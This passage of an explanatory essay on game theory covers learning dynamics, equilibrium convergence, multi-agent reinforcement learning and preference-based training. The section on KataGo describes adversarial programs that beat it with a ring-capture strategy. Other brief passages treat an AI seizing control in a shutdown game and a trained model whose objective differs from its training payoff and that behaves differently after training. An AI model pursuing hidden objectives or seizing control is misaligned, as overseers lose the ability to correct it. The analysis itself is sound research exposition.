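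Suppose Row starts by showing heads 80 per cent of the time and Column 50 per cent. Column wants the coins to differ, so he shifts towards tails. Row then wants tails as well, and her share of heads starts to fall. By the time it reaches 50 per cent, Column's is down to 20 per cent. As Row continues down to 20 per cent, Column gains from showing heads and comes back up to 50. Column then rises to 80 per cent as Row returns to 50, and both return to their starting points as Row rises to 80 per cent and Column falls to 50.

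The players will repeat this circle forever because the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. It is 0.04 at the starting point and 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so they can't reach the equilibrium. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, note that a family of learning rules circles in this game at a constant distance from the equilibrium.

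The average over a full circle matches the equilibrium. The logarithm of Column's odds of showing heads changes at a rate of 2 − 4p. After a full circle it returns to its starting value, so 2 − 4p must average zero and p must average 1/2. At every moment at least one player would gain by switching, but someone who looked only at the long-run record would conclude that both had learned to play half and half.

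In other games, even the average frequencies of the players' actions don't converge to an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley devised this one to show that they don't always converge under *fictitious play*, where each player assumes that the other will keep using its actions in the proportions seen so far, and chooses the best response to that.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
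| Row plays A | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row plays B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays C | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and expect a payoff of 1. Suppose instead that Row plays B and Column plays A. Column gains by switching to C. Row responds by switching to A, then Column switches to B, Row to C, Column to A and Row to B, and the cycle starts again.

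*On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, by Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues, proves that a more successful rule, *multiplicative weights*, also fails in Shapley's game. A player using this rule multiplies the weight of each action by a factor that grows with the payoff the action would have earned. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average behaviour converges to equilibrium, but in Shapley's game it moves away from the equilibrium exponentially fast, except from special starting points, such as when both players begin with the same mix and learn at the same rate. Each player ends up switching between nearly pure strategies, and each spell of playing one strategy is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor. If every spell is twice as long as the one before, each makes up about half of the record by the time it ends, so the average never settles.

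### Why a better rule may not exist

In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that a broad class of rules for adjusting play can't guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. They studied *uncoupled dynamics*, in which no player's rule depends on the other players' payoffs. This restriction is natural because players often don't know what the others want.

Matching pennies shows why such rules have trouble. Suppose Column shows heads half the time, which leaves Row indifferent. Whatever mix Row is using, some payoffs for Column would make the current position an equilibrium. Row's rule can't depend on Column's payoffs, so to stop at every equilibrium it must leave her mix unchanged. The same applies to Column when Row shows heads half the time, so neither player tends to correct their own mix. Near the equilibrium, a pull inwards in one direction then comes with an equal push outwards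 in another, so the equilibrium can't attract nearby play, except perhaps in borderline cases.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) points out that this theorem covers only rules without memory, in which the next move depends on the current strategies alone. A player can also track how its payoffs have been changing and respond to the trend. In matching pennies, this makes the strategies spiral inward to the equilibrium instead of circling it.

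Toonsi and Shamma prove that if a game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all of its actions, some uncoupled rule with memory converges to it when play starts nearby. But they also prove that for every rule of the type they study, there is a game whose only equilibrium it doesn't reach, so the rule has to be chosen to suit the game. Another option is to use a random rule. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) notes that Hart and Mas-Colell found an uncoupled random rule in 2006 that almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium.

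The 2023 theorem by Milionis and colleagues covers every deterministic rule without memory, including those that use the other players' payoffs. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibria form a closed loop with six straight sides. The space of all strategy profiles, like a solid ball, has no hole in it. A rule that carried every starting point smoothly into the loop would in effect shrink that ball onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible.

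This theorem is limited in two ways. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains that the loop exists only because of exact coincidences among the payoffs. The theorem also uses a strict definition of convergence that in effect requires the rule to treat every equilibrium in the loop alike. Without that requirement, a simple rule that moves straight towards an equilibrium chosen in advance converges in every game.

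The 2022 version of the theorem shows that the problem remains even if players settle for an *approximate* equilibrium, from which nobody can gain more than some small amount ε. It concerns games close to the original one, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. For any ε up to about 0.09, no deterministic rule without memory has the whole set of approximate equilibria as its destination in these games. Their payoffs don't have to take exact values, so a game drawn at random has some chance of being one of them. Moving straight towards one chosen equilibrium still works in these games, because that rule ignores the others.

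### The difficulty of computing each step

A player has to know where an equilibrium is to move straight towards it, and Biggar and colleagues argue that this is the real obstacle. Anyone who could quickly compute one step of the straight-line rule could also quickly find an equilibrium, because the step points along a line that contains one, and there is a fast method for finding the equilibria on a given line.

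Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution that we could find by following a path to its end, but the path can be exponentially long and nobody knows a general shortcut. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A method that fast for all two-player games would show that P = PPAD, which most computer scientists doubt.

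Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same consequence follows from any convergent rule whose steps are each easy to compute in every game. This conjecture goes well beyond the known difficulty of finding an equilibrium, because a rule with easy steps might still need exponentially many of them, so it wouldn't obviously provide a fast way to find an equilibrium.

They have proved parts of the conjecture, including that it holds for the straight-line rule. They also describe a more elaborate rule, which divides up the space of profiles so that different starting points lead to different equilibria. If that rule's steps were easy to compute, NP would equal RP, another equality that few experts expect. Other rules come with a measure of progress, a quantity that moves in one direction until play reaches equilibrium. If both the steps and this measure were easy to compute, PPAD would shrink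 to a smaller class called CLS. The full conjecture may be hard to settle, because Biggar and colleagues show that the usual kind of proof, which uses only a rule's outputs and not its inner workings, is unlikely to work.

If P and PPAD differ, no program, however intelligent, can find equilibria quickly in all games. This limit concerns the worst case, and a capable system might still solve most of the games it faces. But the size of a game depends on its number of strategies, which is enormous for a system that chooses among long plans or whole programs.

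### Where learning does settle

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of rules called *regularised learning*. Each player keeps a running score of what every strategy would have earned and gives more probability to those with higher scores, while a penalty stops the player from abandoning the others too quickly. Multiplicative weights becomes the replicator equation when the steps are very small.

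Rules of this kind can guarantee a player no *regret*, meaning that in the long run the player's average payoff is at least as high as any single fixed strategy would have earned against the same moves by the others. When no player has regret, the record of play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, which are probability distributions over strategy profiles where no player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy before a profile is drawn. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the set also includes some very strange behaviour.

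Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, illustrate this with a symmetric game. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You play A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| You play B | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| You play C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| You play D | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

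B always gives a player 1/3 less than A, and D always gives 1/3 less than C. Suppose both players choose B in half of the rounds and both choose D in the other half. Each gets 2/3 in every round. Always choosing A would have given a player 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1/2, and the same goes for C. So neither player has any regret, although both play a strictly dominated strategy in every round.

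Boone and Mertikopoulos therefore look at how the players' strategies move from round to round, not just at the record. Take a set that contains some of each player's strategies. The set is *closed under better replies* if, whenever everyone plays within it, any player who moves outside it alone does worse. Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that learning returns to such a set after a small disturbance, and that no other set of this form has this property. A strict equilibrium is the smallest kind, with one strategy per player. As for single points, earlier work that they summarise found that only strict equilibria are stable and attracting under regularised learning. (Rules that extrapolate from recent payoffs are an exception in some games without noise, as in the inward spiral above.)

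This result counts against cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the players can choose only tit-for-tat, always cooperate or always defect, the only set closed under better replies, apart from the full set of three, is always defect alone. Tit-for-tat alone is not closed, because always cooperate does equally well against it and so must be added. Always defect must then be added too, because it does better against always cooperate. Learning can still end in cooperation from many starting points, but nothing reverses a drift from tit-for-tat towards always cooperate.

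Cauvin and colleagues report a technical gap in the 2023 proof, but they prove the corresponding result for learning in continuous time, with or without noise in the payoffs. They also show that noise pushes players towards pure strategies. Each player repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to playing a single action, and play can settle only at a pure Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so players with noisy payoffs never settle in that game. On average, they drift outwards from the circle they would follow without noise.

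Mixed equilibria are never strict, so they need a weaker test. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) proposes *uniform stability*, which requires, roughly, that small departures from the equilibrium don't grow, whichever payoff-improving rule each player uses. The mixed equilibrium in matching pennies passes this test, but the one in the file-format game, where each laboratory picks the first format with probability 1/3, fails it.

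The two games differ in whether the players could both gain by changing their probabilities together. In matching pennies, Row's expected payoff is 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) and Column's is the negative of that, so no change helps both. In the file-format game, let p and q be the laboratories' probabilities of picking the first format. Each laboratory's payoff is 2/3 + 3(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3), so both gain if they move away from 1/3 in the same direction. This is why learning leads them away from the mixed equilibrium.

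So and Ma prove a general version of this. If a mixed equilibrium and the profiles around it are all uniformly stable, no nearby joint change would make every player better off, not counting the part of each player's payoff that its own choice can't affect. Players who make slightly imperfect best responses and adjust in small enough steps can get as close to such an equilibrium as they like, but getting closer takes longer. Strict equilibria don't have the same guarantee, and learning can settle firmly on mutual defection.

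### How often learning converges

To find out how often learning fails to converge, Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer simulated six learning rules in 2019, including fictitious play and the replicator equation, in two-player games with randomly drawn payoffs. The rules tended not to converge in games with cycles of best replies, like the one in Shapley's game. Such cycles dominated in games where the players had many actions and what was good for one player tended to be bad for the other. Pangallo and his co-authors concluded that equilibrium is usually an unrealistic assumption in games of that kind.

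In games with random payoffs, two players who take turns switching to their best reply are less likely to reach an equilibrium when they have more actions. Suppose each player has n actions and all the payoffs are independent random numbers. Each new reply is then equally likely to be any of the n actions. If it repeats the player's previous choice, play has reached a pure equilibrium. If it repeats an older choice, the players cycle forever. They reach an equilibrium 88 per cent of the time with two actions each, 48 per cent with ten and 23 per cent with fifty. For large n the chance is about √(π/n). Yet about 63 per cent of large random games have at least one pure equilibrium, so the players often miss one that exists.

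In 2018, James Sanders, Farmer and Tobias Galla studied random games with many actions and found that the range of conditions under which learning converges shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Outside that range, play often becomes chaotic.

Biggar and colleagues conclude from such results that game theorists should stop using Nash equilibrium as the default prediction. They would instead take a distribution of starting points and calculate where the replicator equation leads from each. In Skyrms's stag hunt, for example, if every initial share of stag hunters is equally likely, the prediction is a 75 per cent chance that everyone eventually hunts hare and a 25 per cent chance that everyone eventually hunts stag.

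### In defence of equilibrium

Unlike randomly drawn games, many real games have a structure that helps learning. In a *potential game*, a single function rises whenever any player gains by changing its own strategy. If players make such changes one at a time, they can never return to an earlier combination of strategies, so they must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium. Drivers choosing routes to avoid traffic play a potential game, and so do the two laboratories choosing a file format. Biggar and colleagues also mention convergence results for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and for those in which one player has only two actions.

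The one-round prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game. If we give mutual cooperation a value of 0, one-sided defection 2 and mutual defection 3, each switch to defection raises the value by exactly what the defector gains. So the equilibrium, mutual defection, is an excellent prediction here.

Players may do better when learning doesn't converge than they would at the equilibrium. So and Ma cite several studies in which this happened. Shapley's game is a simple example. At the equilibrium, the players choose the same action a third of the time and get nothing, so they average 1 each. When they cycle through best replies instead, they never choose the same action, so in every round one of them gets 2 and the other gets 1.

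## Check the conditions for convergence in multi-agent reinforcement learning

In the learning results so far, the players face the same game in every round. But AI systems trained by reward often face situations where their current actions change what they can do next. A warehouse robot that blocks an aisle, for example, then has to work around the blockage. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several systems learn by trial and reward in a shared environment, so each must also learn to deal with the others. Anyone who expects trained AI systems to settle into a cooperative equilibrium is assuming that this kind of training converges, but whether it does depends on the class of game.

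### Markov games

The standard model is the *Markov game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step, every player sees the current state and picks an action. The state and the joint actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* gives a player's probability of choosing each action. It is *stationary* if those probabilities depend only on the current state, and not on the time or on earlier play. The *value* of a state to player i, given everyone's policies, is the expected discounted total of i's rewards from there on:

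Vᵢ(s) = E[r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …].

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can raise its value by changing only its own policy. Every Markov game with discounting and finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium. A Markov game with one state is a repeated game, and one with a single player is a *Markov decision process*, the usual model for one system learning on its own. Saklakov's takeover model is a Markov decision process because its chance of shutdown is fixed rather than chosen by another player.

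*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example in which two players alternate between two states whatever they do. In the first state they play matching pennies. In the second, Row's first action gives her 0 if Column plays his first action and 3 if he plays his second, while her second action gives her 2 or −1 respectively. Column always gets the negative of Row's reward, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Suppose that in both states Row plays her first action 80 per cent of the time and Column plays his first action 25 per cent of the time. Row's expected immediate reward is then −0.3 in the first state and 1.75 in the second. So V(first) = −0.3 + 0.9V(second) and V(second) = 1.75 + 0.9V(first), which gives values of 6.71 and 7.79.

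### Why other learners break the single-agent guarantee

If the other players' policies never change, a learner can treat them as part of the environment and face a Markov decision process, for which well-understood methods find a best response. *Q-learning*, for example, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Against tit-for-tat, the state is the opponent's next move, which is the same as the learner's last move. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of δ = 0.6, the best policy alternates between defecting and cooperating. It is worth 7.81, while steady cooperation is worth 7.5, because tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only when δ is at least 2/3.

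The guarantee disappears when the opponent is learning too. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two players with identical interests both receive the number in the cell:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You play A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| You play B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| You play C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Early in training, both players try actions at random. With a random partner, A yields −3.3 on average, B yields −4.7 and C yields 1.3, so each player learns to prefer C. Those estimates are correct for a partner that is still exploring, but A would yield 10 with a partner that had settled on A. The estimate of A has no fixed value to converge to, because A's true value changes as the partner trains. By the time the players stop exploring, both are playing C. Neither gains by switching actions alone, so they keep receiving 4, although they have no conflict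 of interest and a central controller would find the reward of 10 at once.

The same thing can happen after training ends. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train and test AI systems mostly on data that doesn't react to them. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it, and the Markov decision process it trained on becomes a Markov game. They argue that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster others adapt and make those patterns obsolete. This is a position paper and doesn't measure the size of the effect, but it identifies a gap in the argument that a smart enough system will find the cooperative equilibrium. A system can be extremely good at fixed problems and still land in a bad equilibrium, as the two players above did.

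### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Since training may stop anywhere, we need to measure how far from equilibrium it stopped. The rewards that players earn against each other don't show this. In the two-state game, Row earns 6.71, more than the 4.74 that an equilibrium policy would guarantee her, because Column plays poorly. If Column switches to his best response, her policy earns −1.26.

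The *exploitability* of a policy in a two-player zero-sum game (one where either side's gain is the other's loss) is how much less the policy earns against a best response than an equilibrium policy guarantees. For Row, that is 4.74 − (−1.26) = 6. In any game, *NashConv* is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, it is also called the *duality gap*.

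In a small game, a computer can find the best response exactly. In a large one, researchers freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it, which is a single-agent problem. The trained opponent may miss the best response, so this method can show that a policy is exploitable but can't prove that it isn't. A low NashConv also doesn't mean the outcome is good. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has a NashConv of 0, while mutual cooperation, which is better for both players, has a NashConv of 4 because each player could gain 2 by defecting.

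This measure shows the difference between a learner's *average* policy and its *current* one. When the two players circle in matching pennies, as they did under the replicator equation, their average policies form an equilibrium, while the NashConv of their current policies stays between 0.6 and 0.9. With larger learning steps, they spiral outwards. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors, starting near the equilibrium. After 2,000 steps, the distance from equilibrium had grown more than thirtyfold, and one player's probability of choosing rock had fallen from 0.4 to 0.14. The average reward stayed at about zero throughout, as it would at the equilibrium.

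A theorem about average policies doesn't describe the system a developer has at the end of training. To use the average, the developer would have to keep the earlier versions and pick one at random for each game, or train another model to imitate the average.

### Where convergence has a proof

The strongest convergence results are for two-player zero-sum games. Shapley proved that if the rewards and transitions are known, a simple procedure finds the equilibrium values. It starts with a guess at the value of every state, solves the one-step game that this guess creates in each state, and uses the solutions as the next guess. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by δ or less. This works because a one-step zero-sum game has only one equilibrium value. In other games, the one-step game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, which leaves the procedure without a unique value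 to use in the next guess.

Learning an unknown game is harder. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026), the players see only the states, their own actions and their own rewards. Zhang's algorithm shrinks the duality gap of their *current* policies at least as fast as t^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where t is the number of rounds. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with more than 500 times as many under the best previous guarantee of this kind. The bound is loose for far-sighted players, who may learn much faster than it guarantees. With two actions each and δ = 0.99, no value exceeds 100, but the bound stays above 100 for more than 2.5 trillion rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

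Zhang also assumes that the game can get from any state to any other in bounded expected time, whatever stationary policies the players use. A game in which humans can permanently shut an AI down, or an AI can permanently seize control, breaks this assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the conflicts that people worried about AI most want to analyse, even if we treat them as zero-sum.

In a *Markov potential game*, when one player changes its policy and the others keep theirs, a single function shared by all players changes by exactly as much as that player's own value. Games with identical interests are a special case (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2021, *Gradient Play In Stochastic Games*). The usual method here is *policy gradient*, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its policy a little in the direction that raises its own value. Each such adjustment also raises the shared function,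 so the players are in effect all doing gradient ascent on the same function.

Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, prove that in a class of games that includes ordinary Markov potential games, policy gradient gets within ε of an equilibrium in about 1/ε² steps when players know the exact gradients. If they have to estimate the gradients, they need about 1/ε⁴ samples from a simulator or 1/ε⁵ from their own play, so getting ten times closer through play could take 100,000 times as much experience. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) cites an earlier proof that the current policies also converge in the limit under *natural* policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities.

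These results are *global*, meaning that they don't require the players to start near an equilibrium. But they guarantee convergence only to some equilibrium, not necessarily a good one. In the game with payoffs of 10, 6 and 4, the players may end up with 4. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, which is also a potential game, the players converge to mutual defection.

*Networked zero-sum games* extend the zero-sum case to three or more players. Each player's reward is the sum of payoffs from separate interactions with its neighbours in a network, and all the players' rewards add up to zero. The players' influence on the next state must split up in a similar way. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, proves that a version of multiplicative weights brings the current policies within ε of equilibrium in about 1/ε iterations.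 The number of iterations also grows with the square of the number of players and the cube of the number of rounds. Every player must know the rewards and transitions and reveal its policy after each update, so the theorem describes a joint computation more than rivals learning about each other.

Ma's theorem requires a fixed last round. Without one, according to *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023), stationary equilibria are intractable to compute unless the network is a star, with one player in the middle and all the others connected only to it.

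### What goes wrong in general-sum games

Interactions between humans and AI systems are unlikely to fit any of these classes, because the two sides share some interests and conflict on others. Games without a special payoff structure are called *general-sum*, and three kinds of negative result apply to them.

**Methods based on action values can cycle.** *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a two-state game in which only one player has a choice at a time and the discount factor δ is 3/4.

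| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | State 1 |
| State 1, Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | State 2 |
| State 2, Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | State 2 |
| State 2, Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | State 1 |

If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 does better by sending too (5.1 against 4). If Player 2 always sends, Player 1 does better by keeping (4 against 0). If Player 1 always keeps, Player 2 does better by keeping too (4 against 0). But if Player 2 always keeps, Player 1 does better by sending (9 against 4), and the cycle repeats. In the only stationary equilibrium, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

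At that equilibrium, keeping and sending are each worth 4 to the player choosing, so a learner that knows only the action values can't tell how often to send. If Player 2 gets 0.25 instead of 0 when Player 1 keeps or when Player 2 sends, each action is worth the same to both players at the new equilibrium as before, but Player 1 now sends with probability 1/2. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same action values but a different stationary equilibrium. So no method that works out a policy from action values alone can find the stationary equilibrium in both games, however accurate its values are.

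They also tested *value iteration*, which extends Shapley's procedure with a rule for choosing among equilibria of the one-step games. On random games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player, 26 per cent of the time none of the rules reached a stationary equilibrium. About 99 per cent of the time, one of the rules found a *cyclic equilibrium*, in which the players keep changing policies in a fixed rotation and no player gains by deviating from it.

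**Stationary equilibria can be too hard to compute.** In one-shot games, a computer can quickly find a coarse correlated equilibrium, the weaker kind of equilibrium that no-regret learners approach. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in a Markov game is PPAD-hard, so a fast general method for doing so would give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria in all two-player one-shot games. The result holds even when there are only two players, they take turns, and the discount factor and level of accuracy are fixed.

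The hardness disappears if policies can also depend on time. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns time-dependent coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time, provided the players share a source of random numbers. In *Hardness Of Independent Learning And Sparse Equilibrium Computation In Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) found that players who learn separately can't always avoid regret in Markov games, although they can in one-shot games.

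**Gradient learning can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium.** Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied players who jointly steer a physical system, each with their own quadratic costs. They proved that policy gradient comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, but some of those equilibria are saddles, which attract nearby policies from some directions and repel them in others. Players who start at random near a saddle almost never reach it.

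A simpler game shows how this happens. Two players choose numbers x and y. The first minimizes the loss x²/2 − 2xy, and the second minimizes y²/2 − 2xy. At x = y = 0, a player who moves alone raises its own loss, so this is a strict equilibrium. But if both start at 0.1, the first player's best reply is 2y = 0.2 and the second's is 2x = 0.2. Both numbers rise, which raises both best replies again, so the players never return to zero. Gradient learning returns to zero only if the players start with x = −y.

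Strict equilibria were more stable in games with finitely many actions. Zhang, Ren and Li even give a rate at which policy gradient approaches one in a general-sum Markov game, though their result is *local*, so it applies only to players who start close enough to the equilibrium. With finitely many actions, a small change in the others' policies leaves a player's strictly best action unchanged, but when actions vary continuously, as here, it can shift the best reply by more than the original change.

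In their simulations, Mazumdar and colleagues easily generated many games with saddles, and the players ended up in cycles whose average wasn't an equilibrium either. But whether players converge also depends on the learning method. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* cites a later proof that natural policy gradient converges in games of this kind with a fixed last round.

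The main guarantees for each class are:

| Class of game | What is proved | Method | Main conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Global convergence of current policies, with a gap of about t^(−1/4) | Regularised learning from own rewards | Every state stays reachable | Zhang |
| Identical interests | Global convergence to some equilibrium, perhaps not the best | Policy gradient | As for Markov potential games | Barakat and colleagues |
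| Markov potential | Global, within ε after about 1/ε² steps | Policy gradient | Exact gradients, or many more samples | Barakat and colleagues |
| Networked zero-sum | Global convergence of current policies, within ε after about 1/ε iterations | A version of multiplicative weights | Fixed last round, known game, revealed policies | Ma |
| General-sum | Local convergence to strict equilibria | Policy gradient | Finitely many actions, a start close to the equilibrium | Zhang and colleagues |
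| General-sum | Time-dependent coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time | Decentralised learning | Shared random numbers | Daskalakis and colleagues |

### Neural networks and partial observation

Most of these theorems assume that a policy can store a separate set of probabilities for every state, and that every player sees the state. Modern AI systems meet neither condition. A language model's state is all the text so far, and no table could list every possible text, so a neural network has to generalise from its training examples.

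Function approximation can leave an error that more training doesn't remove. In counterfactual regret minimisation, a method behind strong poker programs, the average policy converges to equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Garrido-Merchán notes that the neural version has an additional error that depends on how well the network fits and doesn't vanish with more rounds. Some popular designs for teams of agents also can't represent the true value of certain joint actions, and more data doesn't fix this.

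Partial observation causes a different problem. A single agent that can't see the state can replace its history with a probability for each possible state. With two agents this isn't enough, because each must also predict the other's actions, which depend on observations it didn't make itself.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers. A victim is behind one of two doors, and each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If they lose 2 points for choosing different doors, both should follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. If they lose 20, following the signals gives an expected score of −0.4, and they do better to ignore the signals and always meet at the same door, for an expected score of 0. An observer might think they had failed to learn, even though they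 had found the best policy available.

According to Garrido-Merchán, it is an open question whether the guarantees for Markov potential games hold in general under partial observation. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) addresses the special case of decoupled dynamics, where each player's actions affect only that player's part of the state.

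### Superhuman Go programs far from equilibrium

Go should be a favourable case for reaching an equilibrium because it has two players, one side's win is the other's loss, and both see the whole board. An equilibrium player that took each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best humans, so one might assume it plays close to an equilibrium.

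In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested this with the method for measuring exploitability described above, training new programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These attackers won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, so KataGo's win rate was at least 47 percentage points below what an equilibrium player would be sure of. Even amateurs could beat the attackers. Their most effective strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture it, which worked because KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

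In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences against the attack: training KataGo on hand-made examples of it, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of network. Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all the defended programs, mostly with new versions of the ring.

Self-play had made KataGo very good in the positions it reached when playing itself, but those rarely included the ones the attackers steered it into. A group of AI systems that learned to cooperate with copies of themselves could have the same weakness. Neither high scores in training nor a proof that cooperation is an equilibrium of the game would reveal it.

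### Learning from human preferences

In at least one part of AI training, researchers can design the game to have the properties that the theorems require. Developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They then usually fit a score to these judgements and train the model to get high scores. But if people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75 per cent of the time, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.

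*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids scores by making two policies compete. As Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, set it out, the first policy π₁ tries to maximise, and the second policy π₂ to minimise,

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ KL(π₁, π_ref) + τ KL(π₂, π_ref).

Here P(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the probability that people prefer the first policy's answer. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) terms penalise each policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. τ sets the size of the penalty.

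The two policies' payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. If both policies can give only the answers that the reference model can give, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both policies are the same. In the cyclic example, if the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, so does the equilibrium policy. Without the penalty, people would prefer an equilibrium policy's answer to any other policy's at least half the time.

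Cai and colleagues describe some algorithms whose average policy converges to this equilibrium and others whose current policy does. They prefer convergence of the current policy because the developer can then use the final model directly. The convergence theorems describe an idealised procedure, and the preference probabilities usually come from another trained model.

But the equilibrium is a policy, and it depends on the preference data, the reference model and τ. Suppose there are only two answers, and people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time. At equilibrium, the odds of giving A are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(0.25/τ). With τ = 0.25, the equilibrium policy gives A 73 per cent of the time if the reference model gives it half the time, but only 23 per cent of the time if the reference model gives it 10 per cent of the time. That 23 per cent would be lower still if the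 raters' preference were reversed. If raters preferred flattery to honesty, the equilibrium would still be unique, but it would favour flattery.

The theorem also doesn't show that the model holds any particular objective. Like the delivery program rewarded for confirmations, the model may not aim at the payoff used to train it. Two models with different objectives could play the same equilibrium policy during training and behave very differently afterwards.

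## Test the objective against rival objectives

The results on learning and training apply to players whose objectives are given. In reading (b) of the original claim, objectives compete, and egoism beat altruism when success was measured in money. But players in that contest met at random, and egoists defected against everyone. The result can change if players respond to each other's objectives or choose their partners.

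### How objectives compete

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to analyse such contests. Standard evolutionary models give each player a fixed strategy. Theirs gives each player an objective and repeats three steps:

1. Players meet, and each pursues its own objective. They play an equilibrium of the game that those objectives define.
2. Their behaviour earns them *material payoffs*, such as money or offspring, which may differ from what they were aiming at.
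3. Objectives whose holders earn more become more common, through inheritance or imitation.

As with an evolutionarily stable strategy, an objective is stable in this model if, once it is common, no rare rival earns more.

An objective other than maximising one's own material payoff can win, because an objective can affect how others behave towards its holder. The holder can gain more from this effect than it loses by aiming at something other than its own payoff. If an objective affected only its holder's behaviour, maximising one's own material payoff would always win.

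### Two firms and a sales bonus

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 30 minus their total output. If A makes x units and B makes y, A's profit is x(30 − x − y), which is highest when x = (30 − y)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each therefore makes 10 units and earns 100.

Now A visibly adopts the objective "profit plus 7.5 per unit sold", perhaps by paying its manager a bonus on sales. Its best output becomes (37.5 − y)/2. B still maximises profit, and in the new equilibrium A makes 15 units and B makes 7.5. A's profit rises to 112.5 and B's falls to 56.25. A earns more profit with this objective than it did by maximising profit alone, because B sees that A will produce more and cuts its own output.

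B can also adopt a bonus. If A's bonus is s and B's is t, A's profit is

(30 + 2s − t)(30 − s − t)/9,

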